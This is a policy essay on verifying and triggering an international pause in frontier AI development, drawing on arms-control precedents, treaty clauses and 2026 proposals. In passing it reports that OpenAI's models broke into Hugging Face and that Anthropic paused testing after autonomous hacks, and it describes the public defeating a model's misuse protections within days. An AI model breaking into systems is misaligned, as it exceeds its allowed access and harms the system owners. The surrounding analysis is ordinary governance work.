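David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty pausing training today would probably require states to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools, which are still unfinished, would let those data centres restart. A and B could therefore verify a crude halt now, because inspectors can easily tell whether a data centre is switched off, but customers would lose their AI services for as long as it lasted.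 *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technology.

### Catching a breach in time

To be useful, the whole process of catching and answering a breach has to fit within the breakout time:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

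Suppose B needs a month to notice that A may be cheating, two weeks to confirm it, and two more weeks to decide on a response and carry it out, for a total of two months.

That is fast enough if A has to build a new data centre. The fastest recent example is Colossus in Memphis, which xAI built in 122 days in 2024. B could take almost three months to notice such a site and still respond before it opened, and A would then need more time to train a model there. But xAI saved time by using an empty factory, so B's analysts would have to look for new power and cooling equipment as well as new buildings.

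Two months is much too slow if A can cheat with chips it already has. Suppose A announces a halt, but its automated researchers secretly keep working at ten times today's pace in data centres that A says are serving customers. In two months A makes twenty months of progress while B makes none, and its lead grows from seven months to twenty-seven. If three weeks of this work would put A permanently out of reach, B's response comes about five weeks late.

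To pass the test, A and B would have to shorten every step. With inspectors already on site and logs arriving daily, B might notice a breach in three days. If the two states had agreed what counts as proof, they might confirm it in another four. A response written in advance might take a week to decide on and carry out. The total would then be two weeks, a week less than the breakout time. A's lead would still grow by more than four months, since fourteen days at ten times today's pace is 140 days of progress.

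B could tolerate some undetected cheating if A's secret progress were slow enough. Suppose audits leave 6% of A's computing unaccounted for, and progress is proportional to computing. A could secretly advance at 0.6 times today's pace, so a six-month halt would give it about three and a half months of progress at today's pace. The gain could be larger because A would use its hidden chips for the most promising experiments.

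A state with a hidden stock of smuggled chips in a working building could begin forbidden training immediately, while its rival still believed it would need months to build a data centre. Inspectors probably could not reconstruct years of missing sales records during a crisis, which is a good reason to start a chip register early.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws on the history of arms control to argue for checks during training. If inspectors find a forbidden run only after A has trained the model and copied it, they can report it, but B can't reverse it by switching off the data centre.

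### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The main precedent for building verification early is the effort to ban nuclear tests. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both figures reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The negotiators failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

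An international Group of Scientific Experts then spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a full ban. Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996. It has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

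The signatories built the monitoring network anyway. The plan provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, of which more than 300 are in operation:

- 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also detect radioactive gases.
- 60 infrasound stations listen for very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.

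The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, the first when many stations were not yet in place. It also picked up the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and a sound that helped searchers find a lost Argentine submarine. Such uses gave governments a reason to keep paying for the network while the treaty was stalled.

For A and B, the network's speed is less encouraging. After North Korea's test in February 2013, seismic stations detected the explosion almost immediately, but the radioactive gas that pointed to a nuclear test reached a station in Japan 55 days later. A delay of eight weeks is tolerable when a single test gives no decisive advantage, but it would take up almost all of the two months in the slower timetable above.

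The treaty's most intrusive check, on-site inspection, is also unavailable, because states can demand one only once the treaty is in force. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, but the network can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Nobody could use the treaty to send inspectors to settle the dispute.

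The precedent is therefore good evidence that rivals will fund shared sensors and data before they accept binding limits. It is weaker evidence that they will grant access to secret buildings. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in one country can detect an explosion in another, but most of what B needs to know about A's computing never leaves the data centre. If A and B copied the test ban, they would have to bring the access rights into force along with the sensors, even if the rest of the agreement had not yet been ratified.

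Daley recommends copying the joint experiments on a much shorter timetable. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would test what each verification system can detect, how quickly, and what sensitive information it reveals. They could begin with separate national trials or unofficial exercises. IFP similarly recommends that Washington use the new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

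### What the AI companies have offered

AI companies, which would have to admit the inspectors, have begun to ask for verification. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It promised to help build the systems this would require. It also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that carries on while the others pause could take the lead.

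The statement has the if-then form of a conditional commitment, but it is much weaker than a state's promise. "We expect" leaves Anthropic free to change its mind, and the company set neither a date nor a length for the pause. The condition also can't be met until somebody builds the verification. Goldstein (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the company's analysis never mentions China, perhaps the greatest obstacle to such an agreement.

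On 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures the next day (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter.

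The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want the option to slow down, with government-backed checks that hold every company to the same rules. As with other if-then proposals, people who disagreed about the timing could sign it. The drawback of this breadth is softer wording, which Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, thought played down the chance that AI would destroy civilisation.

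By one rough count that Zvi cites, the signatories made up only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though they included many senior people.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* is sceptical of the companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown, pointing out that such calls make them look responsible without requiring much of them. The companies could respond by hosting trial inspections now, with foreign experts among the inspectors. A trial would be better evidence of their intentions than signing a statement, because it would take time and require them to give up some secrecy.

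### Whether to build the tools now or later

*The Scramble*, the essay on an interim deal, argues that officials will at first trust only verification methods they already know, so elaborate chip security and cryptographic proofs can wait until government money and staff arrive. It recommends that today's few specialists instead prepare inspection protocols, thermal and satellite monitoring, and a count of chips as they move through the supply chain.

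Amodo's engineers want to develop the advanced tools now. Their firm builds such tools, so it could benefit from this recommendation, but MIRI also thinks that research on secure evaluations should begin before anyone urgently needs them. The reason to start early is that verification can take a long time to prepare. *The Scramble* allows about three months for the interim deal, while Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years for joint monitoring of data centre entrances, even though this needs no new invention. A hundredfold increase in staff would help, but experts from A and B would each still need time to attack a device before they trusted it.

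Officials may distrust unfamiliar tools, which is also a reason to let them see the tools in use before the crisis. But engineers may build the wrong tools. Amodo admits that some tools can verify only one specific claim, and that it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. A and B could reduce this risk by first agreeing on the response and then paying for the tools to verify it.

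Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown does not have to wait for new technology. They say auditors can read work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, since American and Russian inspectors could count nuclear warheads at each other's bases. They expect a severe AI shock to create the political will, and they think China would have a strong incentive to accept mutual audits if the United States slowed down at home first.

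Their argument is convincing for declared companies, since it would be hard to run a large secret project around auditors who could see the computing records and question the staff. It is weaker for hidden sites, where they rely on chip records, satellite images and electricity use, and the smuggling estimate suggests the chip records are far from complete. A and B would also have to negotiate the auditors' access, and if they left that until a takeoff had begun, they would be back in crisis talks.

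The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it. It also thinks China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up. The first argument is a strong objection to permanent caps, because chips that are harmless today may support dangerous research once algorithms improve. It applies less to a short halt to most computing, when inspectors mainly need to confirm that the machines are off. The point about China explains why A would suspect B's motives for proposing inspections.

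The disagreement over timing is smaller than it looks, because different tools suit different stages of a halt. In the first weeks, governments could shut down the largest data centres and send in inspectors. If the halt lasted for months, pressure to restore ordinary services would grow, and A and B would need taps, sampled records or something similar to restart the data centres safely. They could still improve those tools during the halt. But a chip register, agreed access rights and joint tests need to be in place beforehand, because a sudden increase in funding can't replace them.

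### The cost in secrets

Inspections that reassure B also give it information about A. Daley, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, sees this as a central reason why arms control is rare. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. AI data centres fall somewhere in between, because they are large and visible but one site may serve a chatbot, a research team and an intelligence agency.

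An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly A can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even bare compliance reports might reveal when a company runs its experiments, especially if B combined them with satellite images and hiring records. B could store the data and analyse it again later with better AI. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads A to restrict access, B becomes less sure that A is complying, and B's politicians demand more intrusive inspections.

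Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Researchers change employers and publish their work, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. They may be right about many research ideas. Regular access to code and experiments would still be more useful to B than occasional leaks, and the leading state has more to lose. If inspections taught B enough to cut A's lead from seven months to three, A would lose those four months even if the trigger never occurred.

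A and B could reduce this drawback by opening access in stages. Before the trigger, inspectors would count chips and watch the entrances. Each data centre's owner would keep its detailed records and hand over only their fingerprints. Once the panel declared that the trigger had been met, the other state could demand a random sample of records from the preceding weeks, and auditors could enter the companies. B would learn little in normal times, yet A could not alter the old records without B noticing. The taps would have to be reliable from the start, however, because a fingerprint can prove that a record hasn't changed since its owner made it, but not that the record was true or complete to begin with.

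Daley adds that the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed through the agreed equipment. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. The two governments would therefore have to accept some loss of secrecy and some risk that cheating goes undetected.

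They would also have to practise moving from the limited checks to full access. Auditors need security clearances, interpreters and working accounts on the companies' systems. Waiting for those during the first week of a halt would use up half of the two weeks A and B had allowed for the entire process.

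## Writing the response so that it starts without new talks

Under the rule sketched for A and B, a halt begins as soon as two of the three tests come back positive, without either government having to agree. Cancelling the halt takes four of the panel's five votes. The best-known clause of this kind determined what would happen if Iran broke its nuclear deal.

### The Iran deal's reversed vote

The 2015 deal gave Iran relief from UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to continue the relief, so any permanent member could end it with a veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, set out this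 rule.

1. **Complaint.** A member of the deal that suspects a breach takes it to a joint commission. This stage can last up to 35 days.
2. **Notice.** If the answer does not satisfy that member, it notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
3. **Draft.** Other states have ten days to table a resolution continuing the relief, a rule repeated in the 2025 draft that Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. If none does, the Council's president must table one.
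4. **Vote.** The Council votes within thirty days of the notice.
5. **Return.** If no such resolution has passed after thirty days, the old sanctions apply again.

A permanent member still in the Iran nuclear deal could bring the UN sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. Russia and China could not prevent this by voting for relief.

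A and B could copy the reversed vote, but not the timetable. If A were moving at ten times today's pace, it would add about nineteen months to its lead over the full 65 days, so the halt would have to come before the deliberation.

### The disputes of 2020 and 2025

The United States left the deal in May 2018. On 14 August 2020 it asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later, as Just Security (2020) recounts, the United States invoked the snapback, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act on the notice. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost everyone ignored the announcement. The Biden administration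 withdrew the claim in February 2021.

Britain, France and Germany had a stronger case, since they had never left the nuclear deal. They gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), inspectors had found Iran enriching uranium to 60%, against the deal's limit of 3.67%. A draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes on 19 September, so it would have failed even without a veto. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) dates the return of sanctions to Saturday evening, 27 September, while the Arms Control Association gives the 28th. Both dates are right, because the deadline was midnight GMT, which was Saturday evening in New York.

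China, Russia and Iran called the notice "null and void" and declared in October that the whole resolution had expired. The three European governments replied that they had followed the procedure "to the letter". The European Union restored its own sanctions within days, but China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, did not accept that the UN measures were back.

The clause had therefore worked in law, at least as its users read it. The reversed vote meant that opponents could not veto the outcome, so two permanent members denied that anyone had validly triggered the clause. Drafters for A and B can answer most of their objections in the text.

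| Objection in the Iran case | Possible clause for A and B |
|---|---|
| The United States had left the deal and could not give notice | The panel's published test results start the halt, so neither state has to give notice |
| The Europeans had not completed the earlier dispute procedure | No other procedure has to come first |
| The Europeans had broken their own commitments | A state's alleged breach goes to a separate hearing and does not delay the halt |
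| UN staff had no authority to announce that sanctions were back | The panel's chair announces the halt, and the announcement is binding |

Iran still makes the last objection, arguing in a letter on its Foreign Ministry's website that the UN's staff cannot revive resolutions that have ended.

Good drafting would make a refusal by A easier to recognise, though it would not make A obey. This matters to allies and chip suppliers deciding whether to act against A. The Iranian case also gives a good reason to let agreed tests start the halt, because it shows how long governments can hesitate when they have to start the process themselves. Iran stopped implementing its nuclear commitments in February 2021, four and a half years before the notice.

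### Battleship limits that could rise

The naval powers had tried something similar in the 1930s. Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936, after Japan walked out of the conference and while Italy was refusing to sign. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. What became known as escalator clauses allowed both limits to rise if other countries did not observe them.

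Under the gun clause, the calibre limit would rise from 14 to 16 inches if any of the five powers that had signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose without another conference.

The clause on size required more steps. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, a member could notify the others how far it meant to exceed the limits itself, and why. The members would then consult for three months before any of them went ahead. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building such ships, and Japan refused to say. They gave notice on 31 March and agreed on a limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June. Japan had secretly laid down the *Yamato* the previous November. It would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns.

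Both clauses kept the treaty in force among its members, though neither restrained Japan. The gun clause was easier to apply because everyone could see whether Japan had accepted the limit, whereas nobody outside Japan knew the size of the *Yamato*. The members also benefited unequally. American designers had planned their new battleships so that three-gun 16-inch turrets could replace four-gun 14-inch ones, and the navy made the switch. Britain needed ships sooner, had already ordered 14-inch guns, and had to use them.

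If State C, a country outside the agreement, exceeds the compute limit that A and B have accepted, an escalator could raise their limit to the size of C's largest run, and no further. An escape clause like those in some company policies would free A from its promise altogether. An escalator would suit a standing limit on training better than a halt during a takeoff, when even a small increase might be dangerous. A might also quietly welcome C's run, or help with it, because the run would raise A's own limit.

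### What would stop, and in what order

The sample clause from the beginning requires each state to halt its large training runs within 72 hours, but it would let A's automated researchers keep working. At ten times today's pace, they would add 27 days to A's lead in those 72 hours, even if every training run stopped on time. A company can cut off its AI agents much faster by withdrawing their accounts and computing power, so the response should start there.

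The halt also needs a broad definition of training, or A could spend it improving the models it already had. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's draft agreement that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts later refinement and practice by trial and error as training. It caps this later training at 10²³ calculations, a tenth of the cap on a full run.

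| Time after the tests come back positive | Action in both states | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Cut AI agents off from research that makes models more capable, and start no large training runs | Restore access |
| 72 hours | Save and stop all large training runs, and switch off the listed research clusters | Restart from the saved copies |
| 7 days | The panel confirms or cancels the halt. If it confirms, auditors can read code and messages | A state can shut auditors out again, but they will remember what they read |
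| Up to 6 months | Reopen data centres once inspectors can check their use | Switch them off again |

Inspectors at the data centres and auditors with access to computing records would start work on the first day. Customers could keep using existing models at sites listed in advance, but auditors would have to check that no automated researchers were running there. Safety research could continue if each project had prior approval and a fixed computing budget. Without a budget, a company could relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work.

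### Amodei's waiting period

One measure already in use, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for AI research, could help with the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes it in an outline for a US law on frontier companies. The wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei still opposes a general pause, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

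Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Anthropic regards these steps as experiments, and its safety and security staff can use a new model immediately.

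The wait can start without anyone establishing that a takeoff has begun, but it would cause only a short delay, since research continues with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks, and the postponed training run would delay it by only two or three days. Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rest on takeoff models from the same group, so their similarity is only weak evidence that they are right.

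The rule also needs a precise starting point. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using that version for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI, the auditor could release one named version early, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the exception.

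The main weakness for A and B is that the wait ends by default. They could agree that positive test results suspend every waiting period, so that a model on day 20 of its wait stays locked until the panel releases it. Since the previous model would still be available, they would also have to restrict research to much older systems. One proposal that annawang cites would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier. That would be a useful fallback if a state couldn't cut off its AI agents completely.

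### The law on the first day

A government can promise other states that it will halt AI research even if it lacks the legal power to order its own companies to stop. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identified three US laws that looked particularly promising for overseeing AI, though each has gaps. They thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

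- **The Defense Production Act** lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Lawfare points out that its main powers suit steel mills and tank factories better than AI. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on their training, which is much less than making them stop. Congress also has to keep renewing it, and one extension ran only to September 2026.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** covers threats that come largely from abroad, so it fits poorly when an American company trains a model at home.
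- **The Export Administration Regulations** can restrict chips and technology going to other countries, but they do not obviously reach research that stays inside the United States.

The events of 2026 did not settle the question. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that a June executive order built the framework for overseeing frontier models but did not make it mandatory. That month, Shivaram (2026) reported in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* that it was unclear whether the administration had the authority to suspend AI technology. By October the administration was in effect licensing new models, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it had not published the rules, so outsiders could not tell which models they covered.

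Several proposals would provide clearer powers. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use through a well-defined administrative process. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but officials could not act on the first day if they had to complete the process before issuing an order.

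Aviation law avoids this problem by letting the regulator act first and hear objections later. On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with an emergency order that took effect immediately. The aircraft did not return to service in the United States for more than twenty months.

China's government can put heavy pressure on its companies without publishing an order, but a private instruction would do little to reassure a foreign government. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public, which a halt would have to cover.

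A and B should therefore pass the necessary domestic laws before the agreement takes effect. A's law could require a named minister to issue a prepared order to listed companies within six hours of the panel's announcement, with court hearings afterwards. An American version would have to give that duty to a US official, because a foreign panel's finding might not be enforceable by itself. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as binding American law.

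Such laws would make stopping the default inside each country too. A's companies would have to halt unless A's government openly blocked the order, and the law would support officials who wanted to comply.

### Disputes and force in MIRI's draft

The commitment also needs a quick way to settle disputes over whether a state is still training. In the version that accompanies the book, the accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the agreement's executive council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

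The process would take about a week if the council voted at once. If A were cheating and advancing at ten times today's pace, it could make in that week the progress that would now take more than two months. Some of the draft's other rules are faster because they stop the activity first. The agency can order a pause in a worrying training run until it considers the run safe. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off.

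The council in this version has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It can approve inspections by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. Scher and colleagues instead start with a council of the United States and China, which better reflects who has power over AI but makes deadlock more likely. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

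Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member may take them if there is credible evidence that anyone, including a country outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to try. Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the member must state publicly what would make it stop. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

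These conditions would restrain a cautious government, but they leave the most dangerous decision to a single state. That state must first try trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency, and in a takeoff almost everything would look like an emergency. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe, because a country outside the agreement would never have made it and a member might break it once missiles had hit its data centres.

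The draft at least makes the threat explicit, which might deter some cheating. But A and B should leave force out of the automatic response. They could promise to consult before using it, and neither should agree in advance that the other may attack.

### The comparison with 1914

People who distrust automatic responses often point to the start of the First World War. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop within twelve hours, then mobilised and declared war on 1 August. The German plan required a quick attack on France through Belgium, even though the quarrel had begun in the Balkans. When Kaiser Wilhelm II asked on 1 August whether the army could march only against Russia, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million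 men.

A. J. P. Taylor made the classic case against such plans in *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that statesmen used mobilisation as a threat, and railway timetables turned the threat into a war that few of them wanted. If he is right, A and B should be very wary of any response that begins before their leaders have talked.

Other historians put much more weight on deliberate choice. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders had knowingly risked a general war, and even wanted one, to gain power in Europe. In 1990 Marc Trachtenberg argued that the leaders of 1914 fully understood what mobilisation meant. The Tsar had approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and ordered it again the next day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody could stop it. A German general who had run the military railways later insisted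 that the trains could have carried the army east. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several capitals.

Few historians now accept Taylor's argument in full, but the plans did narrow the choices. In 1913, Germany's general staff stopped updating its plan to deploy against Russia alone, so Moltke had nothing ready to offer the Kaiser. The lesson for A and B is to prepare several responses and make sure their leaders understand them.

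Unlike mobilisation, a halt also makes the other side safer. After Russia called up its army, Germany became less safe with every day it waited, whereas B has no reason to answer with an attack when A stops its automated researchers. A mistaken halt wastes some research time, but a mistaken mobilisation is much harder to undo because the army that goes home first is exposed.

The comparison fits better if the agreement lets states resume automatically. Suppose either state may restart as soon as it can no longer monitor the other's data centres. If a damaged cable cuts B off from the sensors it uses to monitor A, B restarts, A sees this and restarts too, and the halt is over within a day because of a technical fault. Resuming should therefore require the panel to confirm a breach, even though this gives a state that really is cheating a little more time.

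### Making an automatic halt safer

The panel's seven-day review is the most obvious safeguard, and it should come after the halt has begun. If A continued at ten times today's pace while the panel checked the evidence, its lead would grow by about two months. Even with a low false-alarm rate, leaders will accept stopping first more readily if they know what will happen when the review ends.

Penalties, by contrast, should take effect only after the panel confirms the breach. Cutting off A's chip supplies over a faulty sensor would do real harm and might provoke A to retaliate.

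Governments can act more easily before confirmation if the first steps are reversible. A company can save a training run and resume it later, but leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day at an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Companies would want compensation for false alarms, and governments could agree to pay it, since a week would cost about $34 million for a company with that many chips. Payment cannot undo other steps, such as destroying chips or handing over source code, so those should always require a new decision by both governments.

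Graded responses are harder to design. Drafters might start with a mild measure and increase the pressure, as governments do with sanctions. But if the first stage only halved A's pace, from ten times today's to five times, A would gain another four months on B in the first month. Each new stage would also give A a chance to argue that the previous one was enough.

The response would do better to start with the strongest steps that are easy to undo, then order the rest by how much lasting harm they could do. After one positive test, states could bar the newest models from being used in research and bring in extra inspectors. Two positive tests would trigger the full halt. Penalties would follow only after a confirmed breach.

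A and B could also rehearse the first six hours once a year. Each company would cut off its AI agents, inspectors would confirm that the agents had stopped, and research would resume the same day. The drill would show which companies could not find all of their agents.

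## Setting the end of the restrictions and the right to leave

The sample agreement ends the halt after six months, or sooner if new systems pass the agreed safety tests. If A and B never settle what those tests are, they only postpone the hard negotiation from the first week of the halt to the last, when A will want to restart its automated researchers and B will want an extension. The outcome will depend largely on what happens if they fail to agree. If the halt lapses by default, A can wait for the deadline and then pull further ahead. If the halt continues until both consent to end it, B can keep A's researchers idle for as long as it likes. Both governments can see this before they sign, so A will resist a halt with no end date and B will resist one that expires automatically.

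In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how limits on AI should loosen, whereas most proposals concentrate on the limits themselves. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train a model, that the American lead is about seven months, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, members comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap rises one step each time an agreed relaxation condition holds.

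### How earlier treaties end

Finke surveyed the exit terms of the main arms control and environmental treaties.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea, though other members dispute it |
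| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
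| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | Nobody |

None of these treaties includes a goal that would end the whole treaty once it was met. Some have an expiry date, and all have a procedure for a single state to leave before the treaty's work is finished. Leaving out such a goal is reasonable for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But a limit on AI also makes its members give up new products and economic growth, so they will want to know what would lift it.

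### Choosing a relaxation condition

Finke judges a condition by four tests. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met only once the danger has fallen, even though companies will work hard to satisfy it and others may try to block it. Governments should be able to verify it. It should preserve enough of their sovereignty that they would rather stay in the agreement than cheat. It should also have a precedent, because governments will trust it more if it has worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

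The grades below are Finke's own judgements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
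| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but it is not tied to the danger. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the wait preparing for a burst of work the day after.

Expert consensus comes closer to the real question, if governments can agree on what to ask. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. But its members might worry mostly about rogue AI while a government worried about unemployment, or they might be more cautious than any of the governments that appointed them. Finke expects states to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join.

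The council could instead judge progress in preparedness, Finke's term for everything that reduces the risk, from safety research to plans for mass unemployment. It might ask for mathematical guarantees about a system's behaviour, or for a model that withstands determined attempts to misuse it. But a good result on misuse can be misleading. In an example Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the whole set within five days.

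An absence of incidents would be even weaker evidence, because a quiet year under restrictions reveals little about what would happen without them. A state could also stage an incident to prolong the restrictions. If ending them depended on a global AI project, any country whose membership the project required would have a veto.

Scher and colleagues suggest much stricter conditions for lifting their limits, including a field of alignment research with years of successful results, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Six months is too short to meet these conditions, but A and B could set a smaller condition for a smaller step. For example, once auditors can follow what the automated researchers are doing, A might restart them with a tenth of their former computing power. If progress is proportional to computing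 power, A would return to today's pace and its lead would stay at seven months.

### A fixed term and a new body

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, and would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

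The model is the ozone convention of 1985, in which governments committed mainly to research. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would apply the limits on AI from the start and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be agreed later, so that the organisation could first observe how safety research progressed.

This plan allows for the fact that nobody can write good conditions today, but it doesn't avoid the last-week problem. An extension needs agreement, so a member that wants to resume can refuse. An unchanged cap would also weaken over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would in effect be 243 times looser after five years.

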